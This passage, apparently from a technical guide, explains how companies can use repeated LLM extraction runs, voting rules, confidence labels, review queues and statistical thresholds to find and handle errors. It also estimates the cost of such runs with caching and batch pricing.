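More runs can't bring the errors in the 1,000 fields below 30. With a very large number of runs, majority voting would get all 70 unstable fields right, and only those 30 errors would remain. The unanimity rule would discard all 70 fields and leave 30 errors among 930 values, so the values it kept would be slightly less accurate than with five runs. The company can remove the 30 errors only by fixing their causes, such as a vague definition or a missing passage.

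On the 58 fields where the five runs disagree, the majority value is right in about 47 and wrong in about 11. Discarding the values and returning null is therefore better than voting only if a wrong value does more than about five times as much harm as a missing one. That may be true for a drug dose, but probably not for a supplier's phone number.

### How discarding can distort a result

A company that only wants a total or a percentage may not care about any single value. Discarding the unstable fields then works only if the discarded cases resemble the ones that are left, even when plenty remain.

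Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 contracts contain a particular clause, and 200 do. In 40% of those 200, some runs find the clause and others miss it, so the company discards these contracts as unstable. The runs nearly always agree on contracts without the clause, so the company discards only 5% of them.

| | Contracts | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the clause | 200 | 80 | 120 |
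| Without the clause | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

Of the 880 contracts that remain, 120 (13.6%) contain the clause. Every value the company kept is right, but its estimate is about a third below the true figure of 20% because of selection bias. If the company treats each null as "no clause", the estimate falls to 12%.

Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, gives a formula that applies here:

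true share = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

where *r* is the share of documents that still have a value, *q* is the share of those with the clause, and *p* is the share of the discarded documents with the clause. For the contracts, this is 0.88 × 0.136 + 0.12 × 0.667, which equals 0.2. The company knows *r* and *q* but not *p*.

The company can still set limits on the share of contracts with the clause, known as Manski bounds, by assuming first that none of the discarded contracts has it and then that all of them do. This gives a range from 12% to 24%, because the company discarded 12% of the contracts. This method treats the kept values as correct, so the range doesn't allow for errors the model repeats across runs.

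Reading a random sample of the discarded contracts narrows the range considerably. If a person reads 30 of the 120 and finds the clause in 20, the company can estimate that 80 of the 120 contain it and that the overall share is 20%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### Discarding a field or a whole record

Discarding a whole record because of one unstable field wastes much more data than discarding only that field. If the 1,000 fields in the earlier example came from 50 invoices with 20 fields each, the unanimity rule would leave about 58 fields empty. If these were spread at random, they would affect about 35 invoices, leaving only 15 complete records. If they were all in three bad scans, 47 complete records would remain.

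Gun measured the difference on the risk sections of 12,398 annual reports. Four model configurations each returned three lists for every section: the risks, the economic shocks that had already affected the company, and the shocks it expected. Each item had to include a quotation that the software could match to the report. The original pipeline rejected all three lists if any one failed. For the chip company Skyworks, 4 of 32 quotations about risks failed, so the pipeline also discarded two lists of shocks that had passed every check.

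These rejections came from failed checks, not from disagreement between runs, but rejecting whole records has the same effect in either case. Each configuration lost less than 12% of the sections. Because the configurations failed on different reports, only 77.6% of the sections had results from all four. Accepting each list separately raised this to 98.6% for past and current shocks.

The recovered sections also differed from the rest. Excluding very short placeholder sections, 40% of the recovered ones came from 2000 to 2009, compared with 21% of those the original rule kept, and they tended to be longer. Including them raised the share of 2009 reports in which any configuration found a past or current shock from 79.5% to 83.5%. Across all years, the bounds on that share narrowed from 25.0 percentage points apart to 1.6. The regression results hardly changed, even though a fifth of the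 data had been missing.

Handling each field separately has a different risk, which is that it can produce a record that no run returned. In each of the three runs below, the numbers add up.

| | Net | Tax | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Run 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Run 3 | 1,050 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Majority for each field | 1,000 | 200 | 1,250 |

The majority record is wrong by 50. The program should therefore either check fields that depend on each other for consistency after the vote, or vote on their values as a set. Here all three sets differ, so voting on whole sets would return null for all three fields.

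### Keeping list items found in all runs or in any run

When the model extracts a list, the company can keep only the items that every run found, keep the items that any run found, or set a minimum number of runs in between. Requiring every run to find an item removes invented items but also loses real ones, while accepting items from any run recovers omissions but also keeps whatever each run invented.

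Suppose a document contains 100 real items, and each run finds each of them with probability 0.9. Each run also mistakes each of 40 other phrases for an item with probability 0.1. If all these events are independent, three runs give the following averages.

| Rule | Real items kept | False items kept |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 90 | 4 |
| Found in any of the three runs | 99.9 | 10.8 |
| Found in at least two | 97.2 | 1.1 |
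| Found in all three | 72.9 | 0.04 |

Requiring two runs out of three is better than a single run on both counts.

Requiring items to appear in all three runs had a similar drawback in the knee replacement study. A single run covered about 150 of the experts' 180 items. Only 126 appeared in all three runs, while 153 appeared in at least two and 171 in at least one. These counts include only the experts' items, so they don't show how many unnecessary items the longer lists would have contained.

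The rule for which items to keep should depend on how the list will be used. If a lawyer will read every clause the model finds, it makes sense to keep anything that any run found, because an irrelevant clause wastes only a minute and a missing one may do much more harm. If a program automatically pays each line of an invoice, a false line is more serious than a missing one.

When runs disagree, the document can sometimes show which one is right. The University of Maryland page suggests checking whether a column adds up to the stated total. The five lines on the Acme invoice add up to £1,250. When one run leaves out the £310 toner, the items found in both runs add up to only £940, so the longer list fits the invoice.

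### Confidence labels and review queues

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* describes a system that fills in a table of trial results, then rereads the source in several rounds to correct the table. The system labels each value as high, medium or low confidence based on how many rounds match and how clearly the source states the value. If the source needs some interpretation, for example to tell which patients a value refers to, the value gets a medium label even if every round returned it.

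In a test on 30 cancer trials, three models worked together over three rounds. An entry counted as correct only if the result and both ends of its confidence interval matched the publication.

| Label | Entries | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 90.4% |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 23.5% |
| All | 804 | 690 | 85.8% |

Keeping only high-confidence entries would raise accuracy from 85.8% to 90.4% and still cover 92% of the table. Reviewing the other 63 entries would be efficient, since 43 of them are wrong. But 71 of the 114 errors were labelled high-confidence. This may be partly because each round starts from the previous round's values, which makes the rounds less independent than separate runs.

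The system therefore also flags a high-confidence entry if it comes from a blurred figure or if versions of a publication conflict. Those two conditions covered 50 of the 71 errors. Correcting those 50 errors, along with the medium- and low-confidence entries, would bring accuracy to 97%. The review workload depends on how many correct entries meet the same two conditions.

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares a review queue based on disagreement with random checking. The system extracts 133 columns of data from publications on prostate cancer trials. Two agents use the same open-weight model, but one receives all the text and page images while the other searches for relevant pages of text. A person reviews the values on which the agents disagree and those that a separate check of the cited page couldn't reproduce.

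The queue contained 15.6% of the values and 40% of the errors. About 27% of the values in it were wrong. If a reviewer corrected all the errors in the queue, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%. Reviewing the same number of values at random would raise it only to 93.0%. To reach 98%, reviewers would also have to check the values that both agents had left empty, for a total of 63% of the table.

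Ahuja and colleagues also tested deleting every value the page check couldn't reproduce, but 53% of the deleted values were correct. The check sometimes missed a number that was on the page. Their system now keeps values the check can't reproduce, marks them as unconfirmed and sends them for review.

Commercial products use the same idea. Unstract's *LLM Challenge* has two models extract the data and returns null if they disagree. An empty value means that both models agreed the field has no value. A company that stored nulls and empty values the same way could not calculate the bounds from the contract example, because it wouldn't know which documents were unresolved. Unstract advises against using one model twice, or two models from the same provider. It also claims that only accurate data gets through, which no agreement rule can guarantee.

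Romanov and colleagues found some support for mixing models. On the yes/no criteria, votes among five different models matched the human reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for votes among five runs of one model.

When people review only the values on which systems disagree, the values on which they agree also need a check. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a project that extracted 13,595 fields from historical guides. Agreement between systems settled 92.8% of the fields, and a final reviewer corrected the rest. People also checked one randomly chosen agreed field from each of the 60 columns of text and found no errors. With a sample of 60, however, the true error rate among the agreed fields could still be as high as 5%, which would be more than 600 fields.

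### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A company that chooses a threshold because it worked well on one labelled sample may have been lucky. Methods known as conformal risk control add a safety margin. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, as long as the labelled values that pass satisfy

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ α

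Here, α is the highest acceptable error rate, *n* is the number of labelled values that pass, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose the company has labels for the 1,000 fields and sets δ to 0.1. The 942 unanimous fields have an error rate of 3.2%, and the margin is 4.0 percentage points, so the company can guarantee an error rate below 8% but not below 5%. A more precise formula that accounts for the variance gives an upper limit of just over 5%. Both calculations treat the fields as independent, so the margin should be wider if many of them come from the same invoices.

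Kotte also calculates the smallest share of values that any method must withhold. If the model's error rate is μ, the best possible method removes only wrong values, and it has to remove at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model gets 24% of values wrong, reaching a 10% error rate requires discarding at least 15.6% of all values. For the company's 5.1% error rate and a target of 2%, the minimum is 3.2%, or 32 fields. But discarding values on which the runs disagree can't reach the 2% target, because all runs agree on 30 of the wrong values and no agreement threshold separates those from correct values.

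In Kotte's experiments, agreement among ten runs was the best general score for ranking outputs by likely error, with the highest AUROC on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, which tested extraction into JSON, a score based on token probabilities reached 0.82, compared with 0.73 for agreement. The guarantee also depends on new documents resembling the labelled ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests.

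*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAPE, a method that looks for errors in the model's hidden states instead of using repeated runs. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes while the model writes a value. A small classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the value is wrong. SCAPE then uses labelled examples to find which patterns across the layers reliably indicate a right or wrong value, and flags every value it can't confidently accept. The experiments used 50 labelled entries to train the classifiers and 150 to set the threshold for each query. A variant, SCAPE-Hyb, also considers how much the layers' classifiers disagree.

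The table compares SCAPE-Hyb with a baseline that flags values on which repeated samples disagree. Accuracy is measured after correction of the flagged values.

| Documents | No correction | Repeated samples | SCAPE-Hyb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts generated from databases (Spider) | 93.8% | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| Medical device filings | 90.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| Legal contracts | 81.3% | 82.1% | 97.9% |

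The two methods flagged about the same share of correct values, between 4% and 8%, but SCAPE-Hyb found far more of the errors. The baseline used one fixed threshold, and a stricter one would have caught more errors but also flagged more correct values. On the Spider texts, Chao and colleagues also ran database queries on the extracted tables. Because even one wrong value can make a total wrong, only 12% of the queries gave the right result without correction. The share rose to 16% with repeated samples and to 99% with SCAPE-Hyb.

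Higher accuracy requires more human review. On the same texts, SCAPE-Hyb reached 97.5% accuracy when people reviewed 9.2% of the entries and 99.8% when they reviewed 31%.

SCAPE's guarantee is weaker than these results. At the default setting, SCAPE keeps an entry's true status, right or wrong, among the possibilities at least 85% of the time. The calibration counts right and wrong entries together, so if only 6% of entries are wrong, a system could meet the 85% condition and still miss every error. SCAPE also needs the model's hidden states, which closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude don't provide. A company that uses those models can still apply Kotte's procedure to agreement between runs.

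### What to log

The log should make it possible to apply a different rule later without running the model again. Gun could compare his two acceptance rules because he had stored the models' responses, and he only had to repeat the checks. For the Acme total, a log entry might look like this:

```
{"document": "INV-2071", "field": "total",
 "run_values": [1250.00, 1250.00, 1250.00, 1520.00, 1250.00],
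 "rule": "all 5 agree", "result": null,
 "status": "no_agreement",
 "review": {"value": 1250.00, "cause": "model_misread"}}
```

The status should distinguish at least four cases: the runs agreed on a value, they agreed that there is no value, they disagreed, or a run failed. Alongside these entries, the company should keep each run's raw output, with the date, the exact model name, the prompt, the schema and the settings. It also needs to record the version of the matching rule, because adding "Ltd" to the table of equivalents can turn an old disagreement into agreement.

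The log should record every retry separately. Gun's pipeline requested up to 15 answers when a response failed its checks but kept only the latest, so a new answer could overwrite a list that had already passed. With every attempt logged, the company can recover overwritten values and count how often retries fixed or introduced errors.

Reviewers' corrections are useful as labelled data, but they come only from fields on which the runs disagreed, and these are much harder than average. A threshold based on those fields alone would be misleading, so the log should mark which labels came from the review queue and which came from random checks of agreed values. Anyone publishing results from the data should report how many values each rule discarded, broken down by year, document type or any other category being compared.

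## How many runs are needed and what they cost

A company that uses disagreement between runs to find errors has to decide how many runs to pay for. If random errors are rare, a second run exposes most of those in the first. Showing that a field is occasionally unstable takes many more runs, and determining which value is more common when the runs are almost evenly split takes even more.

### The chance of a disagreement

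Suppose each run gets a field wrong with probability *e*, there is only one possible wrong value, and the runs are independent. All *k* runs are right with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ and all are wrong with probability *e*ᵏ. In every other case they disagree, so

P(disagreement) = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ − *e*ᵏ

| Chance that one run is wrong | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
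| 10% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 42% | 63% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

The rows for 10% and 90% are the same because the formula doesn't depend on which value is right. Disagreement is a little more likely when there are several possible wrong values. For a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement, the company needs 29 runs if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and 299 if each has a 1% chance.

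Two runs are more useful than they look from these figures, which measure the chance of discovering that a field is unstable. The company usually cares more about whether the value it is about to store is wrong. If *e* is 10% and the first run is wrong, a second run will disagree with it 90% of the time. When two runs miss the instability, it is usually because both are right, so the company stores a correct value, and both are wrong only 1% of the time.

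In the earlier example of 1,000 fields, the model got 30 wrong in every run and another 70 wrong 30% of the time. The table shows what happens if the company accepts only values on which all runs agree.

| Runs | Fields flagged | Random errors accepted | Repeated errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| 2 | 29 | 6.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 44 | 1.9 | 30 |
| 5 | 58 | 0.2 | 30 |

Going from three runs to five flags 14 more fields but keeps out fewer than two more errors. In the other 12 fields, the first three runs were all correct. After three runs, nearly all the remaining errors are ones the model repeats from run to run.

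### What agreement rules out

If all *k* runs return the same value, the company can calculate how often other values might still appear. The first run supplies the value and the other *k* − 1 test it. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new run returns something else is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/(*k* − 1))

When all runs return the same value, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another run would return a different one is 95% for two runs, 78% for three, 53% for five, 28% for ten and 10% for thirty. Five matching runs therefore can't rule out that the model would return a different value half the time. They also set no limit on the chance that the shared value is wrong.

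Comparing runs on many documents gives a much better estimate of how often they disagree than comparing them on one. Full agreement on 50 random invoices put the disagreement rate below about 6%, and full agreement on 300 would put it below 1%. If two runs disagree on 1% of totals, at least one of the two values is wrong each time, so a single run makes random errors on at least 0.5% of totals on average.

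### Settling a close vote

Finding the model's most common value can take far more runs than finding a disagreement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give a formula for the number needed when the two leading values have similar probabilities, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

runs ≈ 2(*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × ln(1/δ)

Here δ is the accepted chance of picking a value that isn't the model's most common answer. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small δ and a very small gap, but it works as a rough guide. With δ at 5%, a field whose answers split 60% to 40% needs about 150 runs, and one split 55% to 45% needs about 600. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, and the most common answer may still be wrong, so it makes more sense to have a person read the document.

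Using token probabilities can reduce the number of runs needed. Huang's method records the probability of every possible answer at the end of each run, instead of only the answer the model wrote. On a multiple-choice test, it needed 46% to 96% fewer runs than methods that count answers. It requires a known list of answers, so it suits category fields better than invoice totals. It also doesn't help if the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer after reasoning in each run, which is common with reasoning models.

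A vote over only a few runs can look more settled than it is. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the leading answer as reliable once its lead in vote share exceeds 1.16/√*N*, where *N* is the number of runs. For five runs the threshold is 0.52, so a 4–1 split passes with a lead of 0.6. But two equally likely values would split 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases. The rule treats the two shares as independent, although each vote for one value is a vote the other didn't get.

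### Stopping early

Most fields don't need the full number of runs. Adaptive stopping spends more on the difficult ones:

1. Run the extraction two or three times.
2. If the runs agree, accept the value and stop.
3. If they disagree, run the extraction again and count the values.
4. Repeat step 3 until one value has a large enough lead or the runs reach a set maximum.
5. If no value has a large enough lead by then, leave the field empty or send it to a person.

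*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for majority voting under the name Adaptive-Consistency. After each run, the method counts the votes for the two leading answers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. It first assumes that every split between the two is equally likely, so the leader's true share has a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. It stops when the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 0.95. If all the answers match, this takes four runs (probability 0.969). With one dissenting answer it takes seven runs (6–1), and with two it takes ten (8–2).

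On 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems, the method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. Most of these comparisons were with a fixed 40 samples. But with the same threshold, a company that would otherwise make five runs saves only one run on a field where every run agrees. To stop after two matching runs, it would have to lower the threshold to below 0.875.

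*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule, early-stopping self-consistency. It collects answers in groups, usually of five, and stops as soon as every answer in a group is the same. If no group is unanimous, it takes a vote over all the answers. Depending on the test, this reduced the number of runs by 34% to 84%. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 needed about 8 runs instead of 40, with the same accuracy. With groups of five, the method always needs at least five runs.

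Stopping as soon as two runs agree saves the most on stable fields, where it replaces five runs with two, but it misses rare random errors. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, the first two agree in 82% of cases, and the company doesn't see in those cases that the field is unstable. This matters if it uses disagreements to decide which definitions to rewrite. Making all five runs on a random sample of documents, even when the first two agree, would give it an unbiased estimate of how often runs disagree.

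Each extraction run fills in every field rather than giving a single answer, so a disagreement on any one of 20 fields is enough to trigger another run. The company can limit reruns to disagreements on fields that matter.

Early stopping also makes the total cost hard to predict, because it depends on how many documents are difficult. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) fixes the total in advance. Its method takes two samples for every question and spends the rest of the budget on the questions where they disagree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, which makes early agreement more informative, and can stop if the answers match. The closest equivalent in extraction is to use two different prompts. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling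 in LLM Reasoning* (2026) stops sooner by adding the model's confidence to the vote count, and its method cost about 70% less than fixed sampling in one test.

### Extra runs with stronger models

Stronger models gain fewer percentage points from voting because they have fewer errors to correct. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems.

| Model size | One sample | Vote over 16 samples | Share of errors removed |
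|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.1% | 80.9% | 36% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 89.0% | 29% |
| 7 billion | 90.1% | 93.4% | 33% |

The gain fell from 10.8 points to 3.3, but voting removed roughly a third of the errors at every size. A company should therefore compare the cost with the number of errors removed, because a small gain may be worth paying for if errors are expensive.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that repeated sampling has become wasteful. On questions that combine facts from several documents, 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one answer out of 250. On mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples, but only to 99.6% with 15. Loo also found that Flash-Lite's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 samples and attributes this to noise from the additional answers. The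 drop may instead be due to chance, or to errors by the model that Loo used in place of a simple vote to choose the final answer.

Sampling more responses doesn't reliably improve error detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports tests of several detectors of invented facts, using 3 to 20 responses per question. AUROC rose with the number of responses for some combinations of detector and dataset but not for others.

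How much repeated runs help depends on the field being extracted. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), six models copied results from tables in ten papers into JSON and agreed closely on the numbers. The paper concludes that unstable copying is no longer a problem with 2026 models, so repeating such a task is unlikely to find many errors. In the study of heart muscle papers, Romanov and colleagues found that models extracted the two main measurements correctly at least 99% of the time, but identified the type of protein preparation correctly only 80.7% of the time. Extra runs are more useful for fields like protein preparation.

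### The price of 10,000 contracts

Suppose the company wants 20 fields from each of 10,000 contracts. Each request uses 20,000 input tokens, nearly all from the contract, and 500 output tokens for the record. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for December 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One run costs 4 cents per contract for input and half a cent for output, or $450 for all 10,000. Five runs cost $2,250.

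Prompt caching removes most of the difference. The provider stores its processed version of the input, so later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it. Storing the input for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 5% of the normal price on Sonnet 5.5. The model still samples each output separately. For one contract, five runs cost 5 cents to store the input, 0.8 cents to reuse it four times and 2.5 cents for the outputs. That comes to $830 for the whole job, less than twice the price of one run.

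The company has to wait for the first response to begin before sending the other requests, because that is when Anthropic stores the input. If it sends five requests at once, it may pay the storage price for all five. Short documents may not qualify for storage. Spring (2025), which develops software tools for Java programmers, listed minimum lengths of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for the Claude models of that time, and a one-page invoice could be shorter than that.

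Anthropic also halves its prices for batch processing, which is for requests that don't need an immediate answer. This discount can be combined with the one for caching, so five runs could cost as little as $415. But a batch may process the five requests at the same time, before there is a stored copy of the input to reuse. If the customer pays to store the input all five times, the job costs $1,375, more than a batch without caching.

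| Method, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Cost |
|---|---|
| One run | $450 |
| Five runs | $2,250 |
| Five runs in a batch, no caching | $1,125 |
| Five runs with caching | $830 |
| Two runs, then three more on 20% of contracts, with caching | $662 |
| One full run, then four runs on three risky fields, no caching | $2,080 |
| One full run, then four runs on three risky fields, with caching | $660 |

Repeating only the risky fields barely lowers the cost without caching, because the company still pays to process the whole contract each time. For caching to work, the contract must come before the list of fields in the prompt, so that every request begins with the same text. Sending only the relevant page would also be cheap, about $560 without caching if the page has 1,000 tokens. But if the company picks the wrong page, all four extra runs will miss the same information.

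Caching also makes adaptive stopping less worthwhile. Each additional run costs $70 for all 10,000 contracts, so stopping early saves only $168 compared with five cached runs.

OpenAI's prices were similar. At the rates on its *Pricing* page in September 2026, one run with gpt-5.6-terra would have cost $460, and five runs with caching would have cost $960.

Reasoning can raise these costs considerably. If each run produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning, Sonnet 5.5 costs another $300 per run, and caching doesn't reduce that amount. One run then costs $750, and five cached runs cost $2,330.

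Human review may be the largest expense. If the runs disagree on 5.8% of the 200,000 fields, as in the earlier example with five runs, someone has to check 11,600 fields. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, that costs $11,600, about fourteen times the cost of the five cached runs.

### Other uses of the same money

For about the price of four extra cached runs, the company could use a stronger model, add a second model or pay for some human checks. The costs in the table are for runs without long reasoning.

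| Addition to one Sonnet 5.5 run | Extra cost | Errors it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Four more cached runs | $380 | Random errors |
| Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Sonnet | $450 | Any that the stronger model avoids |
| One run of gpt-5.6-terra, at September prices | $460 | Random errors and one model's habitual misreadings |
| A person checks 400 fields | $400 | Both kinds, in the sample |

Paying for a stronger model can be a better way to spend money than paying for more runs. In the heart muscle study, even GPT-5.5's worst single run was more accurate than the majority answer from five runs of any other model. A company whose model is already among the best doesn't have this option.

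In Romanov's test on yes/no criteria, votes among three different models also matched the human reviewers about three percentage points more often than five runs of one model. Using three models costs less if their prices are similar and the company doesn't use caching. With caching, five runs of one model may be cheaper, because each of the three models has to process the document separately.

Having people check a random sample of the 200,000 values corrects very few of them, but it helps the company decide what to spend money on. Comparing the errors they find with the same values in a second run shows whether the errors tend to repeat. If most do, the company should spend the money on clearer definitions or a different model instead of more runs.

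When the aim is to measure a model's accuracy, money can also go towards labelling more documents instead of making more runs on the same ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives the best number of runs for coding tests as 0.53 × √(cost of a new problem / cost of a run). Repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best at about 88 times. Without caching, five runs would be best for the contracts if labelling cost about $4 each. The factor of 0.53 comes from how much results varied on coding problems, so it would probably be different for contracts.
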